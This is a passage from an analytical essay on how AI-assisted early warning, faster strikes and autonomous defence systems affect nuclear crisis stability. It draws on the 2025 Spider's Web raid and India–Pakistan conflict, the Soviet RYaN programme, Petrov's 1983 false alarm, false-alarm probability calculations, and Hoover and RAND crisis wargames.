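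Starchak adds that the bombers had in practice become conventional weapons, which Russia used to fire ordinary cruise missiles at Ukraine, so striking them was a natural act of self-defence. Scholars call it entanglement when nuclear and conventional forces share sites, missiles or command networks, and they usually consider it dangerous because a strike on one threatens the other. In this case it may have made the attack easier to accept. Starchak also concludes that such attacks in a local conventional war will not provoke a nuclear response. One case can't establish that, and Ukraine was an unusual attacker because it had no nuclear weapons to follow up the raid. If American drones had destroyed the same bombers, Russian generals would have had to consider what attack might follow.

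After the raid, Russia mostly moved its aircraft. By 12 June, satellite images showed dozens of bombers at more remote bases, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Relocates Strategic Bombers After Ukraine's 'Spider's Web' Drone Attack* (2025). Shelters took much longer. The defence minister had promised them in July 2024, but a model shown to him days before the raid was a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone. Hardened shelters went up first for smaller aircraft. RFE/RL's *The Coverup*, a set of satellite images from November 2026, shows them at Millerovo, a base near the Ukrainian border where jets stood in the open in 2021.

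Defense Express' *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base* relays a monitoring group's estimate that Russia had gathered almost its entire strategic bomber fleet at Ukrainka by early November 2026, apparently in the open. Hangars at Engels, its main western bomber base, were still under construction. Ukrainka is probably beyond the reach of Ukraine's long-range drones, which had struck more Tu-95s at Engels, but a truck could still reach it, as Ukraine's planners assumed in 2025. Gathering 47 bombers on one open airfield to protect them from Ukraine has also made them easier for the United States to destroy, much like the bombers at the crowded American bases that worried RAND in the 1950s.

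There is no public evidence that Russia made its nuclear forces ready to launch more quickly. Starchak thinks it could not keep bombers ready for immediate take-off even if it wanted to, because it lacks the satellites and foreign radar sites to warn them in time. He worries more that Russia will compensate with other nuclear weapons that nobody inspects any more. It may be slow to do so, since Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026*, find significant delays in upgrades to both bombers and long-range missiles.

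### Four days in May 2025

The India–Pakistan conflict was more dangerous in that both sides had nuclear weapons. Gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement.

- On 7 May India struck nine sites that it said militant groups were using, with missiles and guided bombs. Pakistan shot down Indian fighters, though the two governments dispute how many.
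- On 8 and 9 May both sides sent drones. India attacked air-defence radars with loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target and then dive into it. It said Pakistan had sent several hundred drones across the border in one night.
- On 10 May India fired BrahMos cruise missiles and other weapons at Pakistani air bases. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan* (2025) counts 11 military installations among the targets of the campaign. Pakistan fired rockets and drones at Indian bases, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

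On the last morning of the conflict, Pakistan's military announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. This may have been a withdrawn threat or just confusion, but either way the signal took hours to send and correct, and the crisis moved slowly enough to allow that.

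The best-known claim about AI comes from India. Saima Afzal reports in Asia Times that Indian officials acknowledged using a targeting system that combined live data from drones, radars and satellites with 20 years of intelligence on signals, movements and equipment. They put its accuracy at about 94 per cent. Afzal concludes that AI shortened the time between detection and action, but gives no timings. She mentions a Pakistani air force centre for AI and an exercise in 2026, but no AI system that Pakistan used in the fighting.

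In *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, Nazir and Imtiaz convert the 94 per cent figure into one potentially wrong strike in every 17. But a wrong label does not have to lead to a wrong strike, because an officer can reject it before anyone fires, and software isn't needed to find an air base. The figure would be more alarming in a hunt for mobile launchers. If a system had to recognise ten nuclear launchers among many conventional ones, with an independent 94 per cent chance of getting each right, it would have about a 46 per cent chance of mistaking at least one for a conventional launcher.

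False reports are a better-founded worry. Nazir and Imtiaz say that AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert and fake satellite images of destroyed airfields circulated on 10 May, but they give no source for either. A rumour that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills also spread widely, until an Indian air marshal denied the strike and the International Atomic Energy Agency said there had been no radiation leak. No public evidence suggests that any of these stories influenced a military decision.

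### Did Pakistan have 30 seconds?

In July 2025 Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said the military had "only 30-45 seconds" to judge whether the BrahMos missile approaching Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* treats this as an admission. The Week traces the quotation to a video posted by an account on X.

The missile's speed allows a rough check of the number. *Flying Under The Radar*, by the Federation of American Scientists, gives that speed as about 2.8 times the speed of sound, or nearly a kilometre a second. At that speed, the missile covers about 30 to 43 km in 30 to 45 seconds. Nur Khan is less than 100 km from the line dividing Kashmir, so a missile fired from the line would reach it in under two minutes. A 300 km flight would take over five minutes.

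The curve of the earth can explain the shorter time. A radar 20 metres above flat ground first detects a missile flying at 15 metres when it is about 34 km away, which leaves 36 seconds. The statement is plausible if the missile approached at low altitude and a radar near the base detected it. If the missile flew high for most of its route, or a radar aircraft was watching, Pakistan would have had several minutes. Sanaullah's number may describe only the last radar contact, not the whole warning time.

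He was more misleading about what the seconds were for. Radar cannot show what kind of warhead a missile carries, however long it tracks the missile. Officers would have had to rely on context, such as three days of conventional strikes and the small number of missiles. They also did not have to decide before impact. A government whose nuclear weapons can survive an attack can wait to see what kind of warhead explodes, as Pakistan did. Pakistan had also held its fire in March 2022, when India accidentally fired a missile, almost certainly a BrahMos, into its territory.

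Sources disagree on whether the BrahMos missile can carry a nuclear warhead. FAS notes that American intelligence lists two versions as conventional, although Indian media often call the missile nuclear-capable. CISS's *Crisis by Confusion*, from a Pakistani think tank, argues that its payload of 200 to 300 kg could include a compact nuclear warhead and that some of the aircraft that carry it come under India's nuclear command. This shows that India could arm the missile that way, but not that it has. The doubt might be enough to alarm a duty officer in Rawalpindi, especially as the Strategic Plans Division, which manages Pakistan's arsenal, has its headquarters near the base. India may have meant to ground transport aircraft, but Pakistan could have seen the strike as an attempt to cut off its nuclear command. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately and the other sees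 the act as more threatening than intended.

AI had little to do with this danger. The short warning time was due entirely to geography and the missile's supersonic speed and low flight, and it would have been just as short if a person had chosen the target without AI. Software that recognised a missile faster might save a few seconds, while a radar placed high enough to detect missiles over the horizon could add minutes.

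### How the fighting ended, and what followed

The two armies' directors of military operations agreed the ceasefire by telephone, over a hotline that has existed for decades. Trump announced the agreement and claimed credit for it. Pakistan thanked him, but India insists that the two sides settled it directly. Afzal credits restraint, private contacts and outside mediation. Whichever of these mattered most, people needed time to make calls, and by the time of the ceasefire both governments could claim a victory.

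India and Pakistan have both since prepared for a faster conventional war. In August 2025 Pakistan announced an Army Rocket Force Command to handle conventional missiles, and that November a constitutional amendment put one officer over all three services and created a new post to command the country's strategic forces. India announced a nationwide air and missile defence project, due by 2035. CISS also cites an Indian test of a conventional version of the Agni-5, a ballistic missile previously associated with nuclear warheads. Nazir and Imtiaz report that the Indian navy is adding AI to the management systems of nuclear-capable warships.

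Pakistan's rocket force could raise the nuclear threshold, since a government that can retaliate with conventional missiles has less need to threaten nuclear ones. But it also gives India more launchers to destroy early. India's conventional Agni-5 would leave Pakistan only minutes to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. India's missile defences would protect it from attack but also lower its *a*, the losses it expects from striking first.

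### Does restraint in 2025 predict restraint next time?

Two nuclear-armed governments absorbed fast strikes on valuable bases and carried on with conventional war, which counts against any claim that speed alone leads to nuclear use. But neither faced the loss of its retaliatory force. Ukraine destroyed about one per cent of Russia's nuclear carriers, and India did not publicly aim at Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how a government would behave if a strike destroyed half its launchers.

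Two cases are also a very small sample. If every crisis like these carried a one-in-ten chance of nuclear use, there would still be an 81 per cent chance that both would end without it. At three in ten, the chance would be about even.

The pessimist's claim that both victims have moved toward faster responses fits Pakistan better than Russia. Russia had added massed drone attacks to its conditions for nuclear use before Spider's Web, and afterwards it chose to keep its bombers farther away and shelter them in hangars. Starchak notes that Russian officers had resisted hangars partly because they slow aircraft down, so this change favoured survival over speed. Hyatt (2026), in *Putin vows Russia will respond with 'all weapons at our disposal'*, reports new nuclear warnings in the autumn of 2026, but these concerned a possible NATO attempt to isolate Kaliningrad, Russia's exclave on the Baltic.

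India and Pakistan are both building forces that can carry out, on the first night of a war, the kind of strikes they made on the fourth day of the 2025 conflict. Three days of limited strikes had given Pakistani officers good reason to think that the missile heading for Nur Khan was conventional. If a war opened with missile strikes on air bases, they would have to judge whether the missiles were conventional without that evidence.

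## Machine warning of attack, from the Soviet RYaN programme to current AI

The Pakistani officers who watched a missile approach Nur Khan had minutes at most to judge it. People who think AI will make surprise attack less likely want to use it to give such officers more time and better evidence. Preparing an attack leaves traces, and a defender who notices them can send launchers out of their garrisons, submarines to sea and bombers into the air, so that the attack destroys less and brings heavier retaliation. Ellsberg's threshold for striking first therefore rises on both sides.

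Better warning could also prevent an unintended war. Software that correctly rejects a false report of incoming missiles protects both the country that owns it and that country's adversary.

### Days ahead and minutes ahead

Strategic warning comes days or weeks before an attack, while tactical warning is the detection of an attack already under way. Official usage is looser, and the Nautilus Institute quotes an instruction from US Strategic Command, which runs the American nuclear forces, that applies "strategic warning" to any notice that hostilities may be imminent, even minutes before they start. But warning days ahead relies on different evidence from warning minutes ahead, and AI would help with each in a different way.

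A military preparing to attack may leave scattered signs, such as cancelling leave, moving fuel and blood supplies forward, changing its radio habits and sending ships out of port. Each of these also happens for innocent reasons, and satellites take far more pictures than analysts can study. A program can learn what is normal at each base, flag departures from it, and detect when small changes occur at many bases in the same week. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, made this case in an August 2026 speech, saying AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would spot them.

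Once missiles are in the air, the evidence comes from a few expensive sensors. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes three jobs for software in that half hour. It can use an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard tracks that are not missiles, compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault. Monitoring for faults might have helped in June 1980, when a faulty 46-cent chip made American command posts display a Soviet attack that did not exist.

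Machine learning is well suited to launch detection because there are many real launches to learn from. DVIDS's *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony* reports that the US Missile Warning Center processed more than 7,700 missile events under one recent commander, including Iranian salvos against Israel. Its crews also gave American leaders the first notification in the India–Pakistan crisis of May 2025. Horowitz objects that developers would have to train warning software on simulated data, since there is no large record of nuclear attacks. This objection applies more to interpreting a launch than to detecting one, because a program can study thousands of real missiles but has no example of the opening minutes of a nuclear war.

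### The Global Information Dominance Experiments

The best-documented attempt to get days of warning from AI is the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), a series of trials started by US Northern Command, which defends North America, under General Glen VanHerck. U.S. Northern Command (2021) describes the first, in December 2020, as a table-top exercise to prototype AI alerts of threatening troop movements. According to FedScoop's *Northern Command using data platform to better detect incoming threats*, participants worked out how they would cooperate if they had such an alert system. The second, in March 2021, tested three programs called Cosmos, Lattice and Gaia in a scenario with two powerful opponents. The third ran from 8 to 15 July 2021 and involved all 11 US combatant commands.

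Discussing the third round in *NORTHCOM Commander Gen. Glen D. VanHerck Conducts Press Briefing* (2021), VanHerck explains that software learns the average number of cars in a car park near a rival's base. When the number changes by more than a set amount, an alert prompts someone to point a satellite at the site. He claimed that his command had been doing this for over a year and was getting earlier warning: "I'm talking not minutes and hours, I'm talking days." The method needed no new sensors because it used existing pictures and signals that analysts had reached late or never. He said about 98 per cent of the raw data from the radars across northern Canada and Alaska had gone unexamined until a program called Pathfinder began to process all of it.

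Much less is public about what the trials demonstrated. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Exercise Tests DOD's Integrated Deterrence* (2021) reports that the July experiment centred on threats to supply lines, such as the closure of the Panama Canal, and that much of it was classified. The final stage used live stand-ins for enemy threats to test software that proposes deterrent and defensive options, according to the official release carried by Air University. These trials tested coordination after an alert. Northern Command did not publish how many real preparations its alerts had caught or how many alerts were false alarms.

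In an interview with Breaking Defense, VanHerck gave a hypothetical example of what the tools could do. He imagined how diplomats could have used three extra days' notice of the Russian troop build-up near Ukraine in March 2021. Most of those troops would have looked the same in satellite images whether Moscow meant to invade or to frighten. Russia announced a partial withdrawal in April 2021, built up its forces again that autumn and invaded in February 2022. A program that predicted war from vehicle counts would have raised a false alarm in the spring, although its prediction would have been correct in the autumn.

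Examining fifty times as much radar data also produces fifty times as many false alerts if the chance of a false alert per item stays the same. A small example occurred over North America in February 2023. After a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, VanHerck admitted that his command had failed to detect earlier ones. Operators widened the radar filters to pick up smaller and slower objects, and within days fighters had shot down three of them. President Biden later said that they were most likely balloons belonging to companies, hobbyists or researchers. The extent of Pathfinder's use at that time is not public.

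The experiments have since moved away from warning. The Pentagon's AI office took them over in 2022 and has run one roughly every 90 days. DefenseScoop's *CDAO leaves edge data mesh nodes behind with Indo-Pacom* (2025) reports that the thirteenth, in spring 2025, mainly tested ways to share data over bad connections and added several generative AI tools to military workflows. An internal list of its successes included shorter "decision-loops". The later trials therefore measured progress partly by how quickly leaders could decide, although VanHerck had wanted to give them more time to think.

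### AI in missile warning in 2025 and 2026

The United States has retired the last two satellites from a series that had watched for missile launches since 1970, according to *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026). GAO (2026), the US government's audit office, reports that their replacements include a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, with nearly $11 billion committed so far. The designers want to track hypersonic weapons, which manoeuvre at high speed and are hard to follow with the older satellites. Hundreds of satellites will produce far more data than crews can inspect by eye, so some automation is unavoidable.

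Most public information about the AI itself concerns plans. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to reduce false missile tracks. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* mentions a program that would instantly identify the type of missile a warning crew is tracking, but only as an example of what AI could do. The most detailed document is a request for proposals that Peck (2026) describes in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*. In it, the Pentagon asks for software that merges video, radar, satellite images and secret reports into alerts within five seconds, and preferably two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and, depending on the setting, go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or directly to another machine.

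People need minutes to check a report and explain it, so a few seconds' delay barely affects how long a president has to decide. The confidence score may matter more. If the screen shows "missile launch, 99 per cent", the number describes how closely the signal resembles the launches in the training data. A leader could easily misread it as a 99 per cent chance that the country is under attack. The actual chance is usually much lower.

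### RYaN: counting lit windows

The Soviet Union tried to compute the risk of attack 40 years before Northern Command started counting parked cars. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, announced the programme, called RYaN, to his officers in May 1981. The name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The programme consisted of a computer model in Moscow and a list of signs for officers abroad to watch for.

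A review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, finished in 1990 and released in 2015, gives the fullest public account of the model. The model weighed about 40,000 military, economic and political items and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. KGB analysts regarded 60 as safe and anything below 40 as dangerously inferior. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The model did not measure American intentions, yet its score encouraged readers to treat Soviet weakness as a forecast of attack.

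Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence, later published the RYaN instructions his station received in 1983. They told officers to count the lit windows and parked cars at the Ministry of Defence outside working hours, to watch for unusual activity among church and bank leaders, and to note any rise in the price paid to blood donors. Moscow seems not to have known that British donors are unpaid. A later East German list had 292 indicators of a possible attack.

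The KGB's London station had to report every two weeks. Gordievsky recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but that telling Moscow its fears were foolish would not help anyone's career, so they reported whatever matched the list. Headquarters took the steady supply of alarming details as confirmation and asked for more. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, called the work a burdensome waste of time in his memoirs, though his service did it anyway.

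Historians dispute how dangerous this was. Much of the argument concerns Able Archer 83, a NATO exercise in November 1983 in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet military put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on alert. An American intelligence estimate the following spring concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a real danger of imminent war. The 1990 review instead concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with Moscow on a hair trigger. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), sides with the earlier view. He uses Eastern European archives to argue that RYaN was still under construction in 1983 and that Soviet commanders, who had watched many such exercises, recognised this one as an exercise.

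Miles's account is persuasive on Able Archer, since no document has surfaced of a Soviet leader preparing to fire because of it. It is less reassuring about RYaN, which was barely running in 1983 and so had little chance to do harm. The reporting loop that Gordievsky described does not depend on how close war was, and present-day software could reproduce it with better data. Somebody still has to choose the indicators, and a service that fears an attack will choose those a frightened person would look for. The software can't identify which of them are worthless, because it has no real attacks to learn from.

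### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tensions were high after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had reached the satellite's sensors at an angle that made it look like the heat of rocket engines.

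Petrov later said he had expected a real American attack to begin with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. The system was also new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radars showed nothing, although at first the missiles would have been below their horizon. He also admitted he had not been certain.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because Petrov's report would have gone to the General Staff and then to Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, and each could have waited for radar confirmation. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, Dennis Phua points out that the warning did not automatically lead to a decision to counterattack. But a false report from Petrov would have used up several of the minutes his superiors had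 to decide. Horowitz worries that a government confident in AI warning might employ fewer watch officers or none, and that any who remain could be prone to automation bias.

A modern AI program might well have rejected Oko's false signal at once, which supports the optimists, but probably only if its training data had included sunlight reflecting off clouds at that angle. Petrov's best argument came from outside the sensor data, from his belief that an American government would not start a war with only five missiles. Software can use this kind of reasoning too, but an enemy who knows the rule can then exploit it by opening an attack with five missiles.

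### The false-alarm calculation

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A good warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of the days without one. When the alarm goes off, the chance that it is real is about 9 per cent.

Over 10,000 days, or about 27 years, there will be one attack on average, which the system almost certainly detects. There will also be about ten false alarms. So roughly one alarm in 11 is real. More exactly,

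(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) = 0.09.

Thus only 9 per cent of alarms from a system that is right 99.9 per cent of the time on quiet days would be genuine, because attacks are so rare. Raising the detection rate from 99 per cent to 100 per cent would leave that figure at 9 per cent. Reducing false alarms would help much more, so the Space Force's interest in removing false tracks is well placed.

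A second sensor of equal quality makes warnings much more reliable if it fails independently of the first. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, and the chance that both detect a real attack is still 98 per cent. When both alarms sound, the probability of attack rises to about 99 per cent. This is why the American and Soviet systems paired infrared satellites with radar, which a reflection from a cloud cannot trigger.

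The improvement disappears quickly if some causes of error affect both sensors:

| Share of one sensor's false alarms that also fool the other | Chance that a double alarm means attack |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| Half | 16% |
| All | 9% |

AI could make the sources in a warning network less independent without anyone noticing. If one program merges the satellite and radar data before a person sees either, a single fault or intruder can corrupt both. Even two programs from different companies may have been trained on the same recordings and share the same blind spots. An officer who sees three high-confidence alerts cannot easily tell whether they rest on separate evidence or all come from the same piece.

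The chance that an alarm is real also depends heavily on the daily chance of an attack, which nobody can measure. A daily chance of 1 in 10,000 amounts to 3.6 per cent a year and 77 per cent over 40 years, which looks too high for ordinary times given that no nuclear attack has happened since 1945. If the daily chance is 1 in a million, a single alarm is real only 0.1 per cent of the time, and even a double alarm from independent sensors is about as likely to be false as real. If it is 1 in 100, as a frightened leader might assume in a crisis, a single alarm is real 91 per cent of the time.

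Strategic warning therefore affects how leaders read tactical warning. If a programme like RYaN has persuaded them that the enemy is preparing to strike, they will believe a false alarm they would have dismissed a month earlier. The two errors can reinforce each other even if they come from unrelated machines. When Petrov faced the Oko report, RYaN officers had orders to look for signs of war. Fortunately, he based his judgement on the oddities in the report itself.

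### Israel's missed warning of 7 October 2023

A 9 per cent chance of attack is far too small to justify firing nuclear missiles, but it is ample reason to send soldiers to guard a border fence. On 7 October 2023 Israel had warnings that might have justified at least sending soldiers, but it did not act on them in time. Hamas-led fighters broke out of the Gaza Strip at dawn, killed about 1,200 people and took 251 hostages.

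Few borders had more surveillance equipment than Israel's border with Gaza. Israel had finished a barrier there in 2021, at a cost of about $1.1 billion, with cameras, radar, underground sensors and remotely operated guns. Its intelligence services also intercepted communications inside Gaza on a large scale. The attackers used small drones to drop explosives on the communication towers and gun stations, which disabled much of the system in the first minutes, and then cut through the fence in dozens of places.

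The strategic warning was even better. More than a year earlier, Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan of about 40 pages that described this kind of assault. In July 2023 an analyst in Unit 8200, which handles intercepted signals, warned that Hamas was rehearsing something that closely matched it. A superior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. Soldiers who watched the border cameras had also reported unusual training. These dismissals reflected a settled belief among Israel's leaders that Hamas was deterred and wanted calm.

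On the night of 6 October 2023, Israeli intelligence noticed that people in Gaza were switching on Israeli SIM cards. Hamas members had done that before without attacking. Senior officers consulted by telephone, judged an exercise more likely than an attack, and planned to look again in the morning. They were also reluctant to make visible moves that could reveal how they knew about the SIM cards.

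Israeli officers had most of the important facts before Hamas attacked in October 2023, but they misjudged what Hamas intended. Supporters of machine warning can reasonably argue that it would have helped. Different people held the information about the plan, the rehearsals and the SIM cards, and software that put it all on one screen at midnight before the attack might have changed the discussion. Software also has no reputation to protect if the theory that Hamas was deterred proves wrong. But software that weighed the facts as its users did would have reached the same conclusion, and if it had sounded an alarm on each earlier night when the SIM cards came on, its users might have been ignoring it by October.

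Under RYaN, Moscow expected an attack and found signs of one everywhere. Israel's leaders made the opposite mistake before 7 October, when they did not expect an attack and explained away the signs of one. In both cases, more data did little to correct leaders' prior expectations.

### Does earlier warning buy time?

Horowitz argues that AI warning software can give leaders more time to decide, because recognising a launch sooner would restore some of the minutes that faster missiles take away. Leaders with more time can reason carefully instead of reacting by instinct, so they are less likely to order a hasty strike in response to a false warning. Horowitz also sees a danger in trusting the software too little, since the benefit is lost if it correctly identifies a false alarm and nobody believes it. Yet he thinks slightly too much doubt may be healthy when judging whether missiles are coming.

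In a rough timetable, an intercontinental missile flies for 30 minutes. Satellites take one minute to detect it, people take nine to check the report and brief the president, and sending and carrying out a launch order takes five. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. If AI cuts the checking and briefing from nine minutes to four, the president has 20 minutes, a third more. The extra time could be enough for radar to confirm whether the attack is real.

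The same time saving has a different effect when a nearby submarine fires a missile with a flight time of 12 minutes. Without AI, the steps before and after the decision take 15 minutes, so the president cannot launch before impact and can only retaliate afterwards. With AI, those steps take ten minutes, which leaves only two minutes to decide whether to launch. Faster warning in this case makes launch on warning possible, and with it the risk of launching in response to a false alarm.

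China may be shifting toward a policy of launching on warning, which requires satellites and radars that can detect an incoming attack. Gebara (2026), an American general, described this shift in testimony to the US Congress, though he has some interest in portraying Chinese forces as threatening. If the description is right, better warning systems have encouraged the policy under which their errors are most dangerous.

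Phua's objection concerns the hours and days before a missile launch. He argues that detection can become much faster but interpretation cannot, because leaders still have to assess an opponent's motives, consult allies and consider how their own actions will look. When China held military exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, neighbouring governments saw the ships and aircraft but could not be sure whether they were a political message, coercion or preparation for war. Governments also need less confidence to take a precaution than to reach a conclusion, so a government that receives an alert on Monday may move forces on Tuesday but not understand the alert until Friday. Earlier warning can lengthen this gap between acting and understanding.

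Horowitz and Phua describe different uses of the extra warning time. Horowitz is right if leaders use the added days to think and make telephone calls, and Phua is right if they use them to deploy forces. VanHerck's plans included both. In 2021 a reporter asked him whether alerts built on fearful assumptions could become self-fulfilling. He replied that the effect would be "exactly the opposite", because the United States learned of a rival's moves late and had to react in a hurry. With more notice, he said, it could make telephone calls and also position forces.

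The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 are the best recent test of early warning. American intelligence detected the preparations early and judged their purpose correctly, and Washington published much of what it knew. The warning did not deter Moscow, but it helped Ukraine's partners prepare their response. Ukraine also saved some aircraft and air-defence units by moving them shortly before the first missiles landed. Extra time protected forces even though diplomacy failed, much as the optimists predict. But Russia did not fear that Ukraine would strike first, so the case cannot show how the same preparations would look to a nuclear-armed rival that feared attack.

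### When a defender's alert looks like an attack

Steps that protect a nuclear force, such as dispersing mobile launchers, sending submarines to sea or moving leaders to bunkers, can look like preparation to use it. A country planning a first strike would take all of these steps, and so would a country that feared one.

A sign is evidence of a coming attack only to the extent that attackers show it more often than worried defenders do. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival is about to attack. It then sees the rival disperse its launchers, which an attacker would do 90 per cent of the time and a worried defender 60 per cent of the time. This should raise the government's estimate only to 7 per cent. If it wrongly assumes that defenders disperse their launchers only 5 per cent of the time, the estimate jumps to 49 per cent. RYaN's list made this mistake easy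 because it included signs such as lights left on at the Ministry of Defence, which would also have appeared if Britain had expected a Soviet attack.

Two automated warning networks could quickly and repeatedly classify precautions as signs of attack. One side's software detects an exercise, its commanders raise readiness, and the other side's software counts that as a sign of attack. Phua calls this a case where prudent precaution changes the situation that leaders are trying to interpret. It can happen without either program malfunctioning, and each side can truthfully tell its allies that it is only responding.

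During the Able Archer exercise in 1983, Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet aircraft in East Germany were on alert. He kept one alert from leading to another by recommending that American forces not raise their own readiness in reply. The 1990 review considered his choice fortunate but not well informed, since he did not know how worried Moscow might be. A warning system that rewarded quick responses would have pushed him to recommend raising readiness.

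Phua proposes that leaders ask, before acting on an alert, whether others will see the response, whether they can reverse it, whether it commits them to something, and whether it closes off options. Moving more analysts onto the problem passes all four tests. Telephoning the rival also passes, although it reveals that someone has noticed. Sending launchers onto the roads is reversible but highly visible, and firing them is neither reversible nor deniable. Each successive step should require a higher probability of attack to justify it. If being caught without an extra day's guard on a border would be a thousand times worse than posting one, the guard is worth posting at any chance of attack above 0.1 per cent.

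A submarine already on patrol adds no new activity for a rival's software to count in a crisis, but a state whose weapons sit in garrisons has to decide whether to move them in full view while the evidence of an attack is still poor.

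## Crisis games and experiments with fast AI systems

No two major powers have fought each other with fast AI systems on both sides, so researchers use games to study how their leaders might behave. Players act as leaders in an invented crisis, and the organisers can change one detail, such as the accuracy of a weapon, and run the game again. A game can reveal choices that its designers did not expect, but it can't measure the probability of war, partly because players know that nobody will die. League and Dawson (2026) add in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that games give players a strong bias toward action that real leaders don't share.

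A government that mistakes its rival's precautions for preparations to attack overestimates *p*, the chance that it is about to be attacked. Crisis games could test whether fast AI systems make this mistake more likely, but most measured other things.

### Machine speed in RAND's game

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a game in which players managed a conventional crisis with crewed and uncrewed forces and could decide how much freedom to give the autonomous ones. RAND reports that the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation.

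The "flash crash" of 2010 roughly illustrates how this can happen. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, relays the comparison from Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official. Trading programs reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 9 per cent within minutes. The index recovered in less than an hour, but the sinking of a destroyer cannot be reversed.

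Players in the RAND game also changed the machines' settings to show resolve. A commander who lets a weapon fire without human approval makes the threat harder to withdraw and therefore more credible. Keating describes a thought experiment by Horowitz in which President Kennedy programs the ships blockading Cuba to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to pass. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because people have less control over them. If so, leaders might delegate authority to machines even when they don't need the speed.

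RAND calls its report exploratory, and its conclusions about play come from one wargame. RAND attributes the danger to the speed of machine decisions, the ways they differ from human thinking, and people's inexperience with such systems. A weapon on an autonomous setting acts faster and without permission. To find out whether the speed or the lack of permission caused the escalation, the organisers would have needed another game with autonomous weapons that reacted slowly.

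### An AI defence system near Taiwan

The Hoover Institution at Stanford University has run a larger game several times. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near the Taiwan Strait, and one boat fires on a helicopter. The American commander asks to switch on an AI system that links all the ships' defences and chooses targets for them. Players take the roles of deputy cabinet officials and advise the president whether to let the system fire by itself, require a person to approve each shot, or leave it off. According to the Hoover Institution's briefing for players, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), full autonomy makes the ships 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat because they can engage targets faster.

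*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The organisers told some teams that the AI system had judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time in tests, and told others 95 to 99 per cent. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations.

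This is worrying, because accuracy matters a great deal when a system makes many judgements. The script mentions hundreds of incidents in three days. If there were 300, a system with 70 per cent accuracy would misjudge 90 of them on average, and one with 99 per cent accuracy would misjudge three. Even the better system would have only about a 5 per cent chance of judging all 300 correctly. Some mistakes would be harmless, such as misjudging a boat that soon turned away, but a single wrong shot could start a war. The experts may have reasoned that no realistic accuracy was good enough, or they may not have considered the numbers.

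In the second half of the game, the president switches the system on whatever the players advised. A destroyer then fires on the militia boats and kills Chinese fishermen. Next, some teams learned that China was taking control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learned that it had protested, announced exercises and withdrawn its boats from around the carrier. This difference did change the teams' responses.

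Keating took part in a version that congressional staff and China specialists played in autumn 2025. His team played Chinese military leaders. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. Every group insisted on keeping a human in the loop and kept to that rule as the crisis worsened, but the script had the system fire anyway and kill Americans.

Because the organisers wrote the misfire into the script, the game can't show how often such accidents would happen or whether human approval would prevent them. It does show how officials might react to one. A useful comparison would be a version in which a frightened sailor fired the same shots. Leaders might find a machine's mistake easier to apologise for, or their opponent might refuse to believe it was a mistake.

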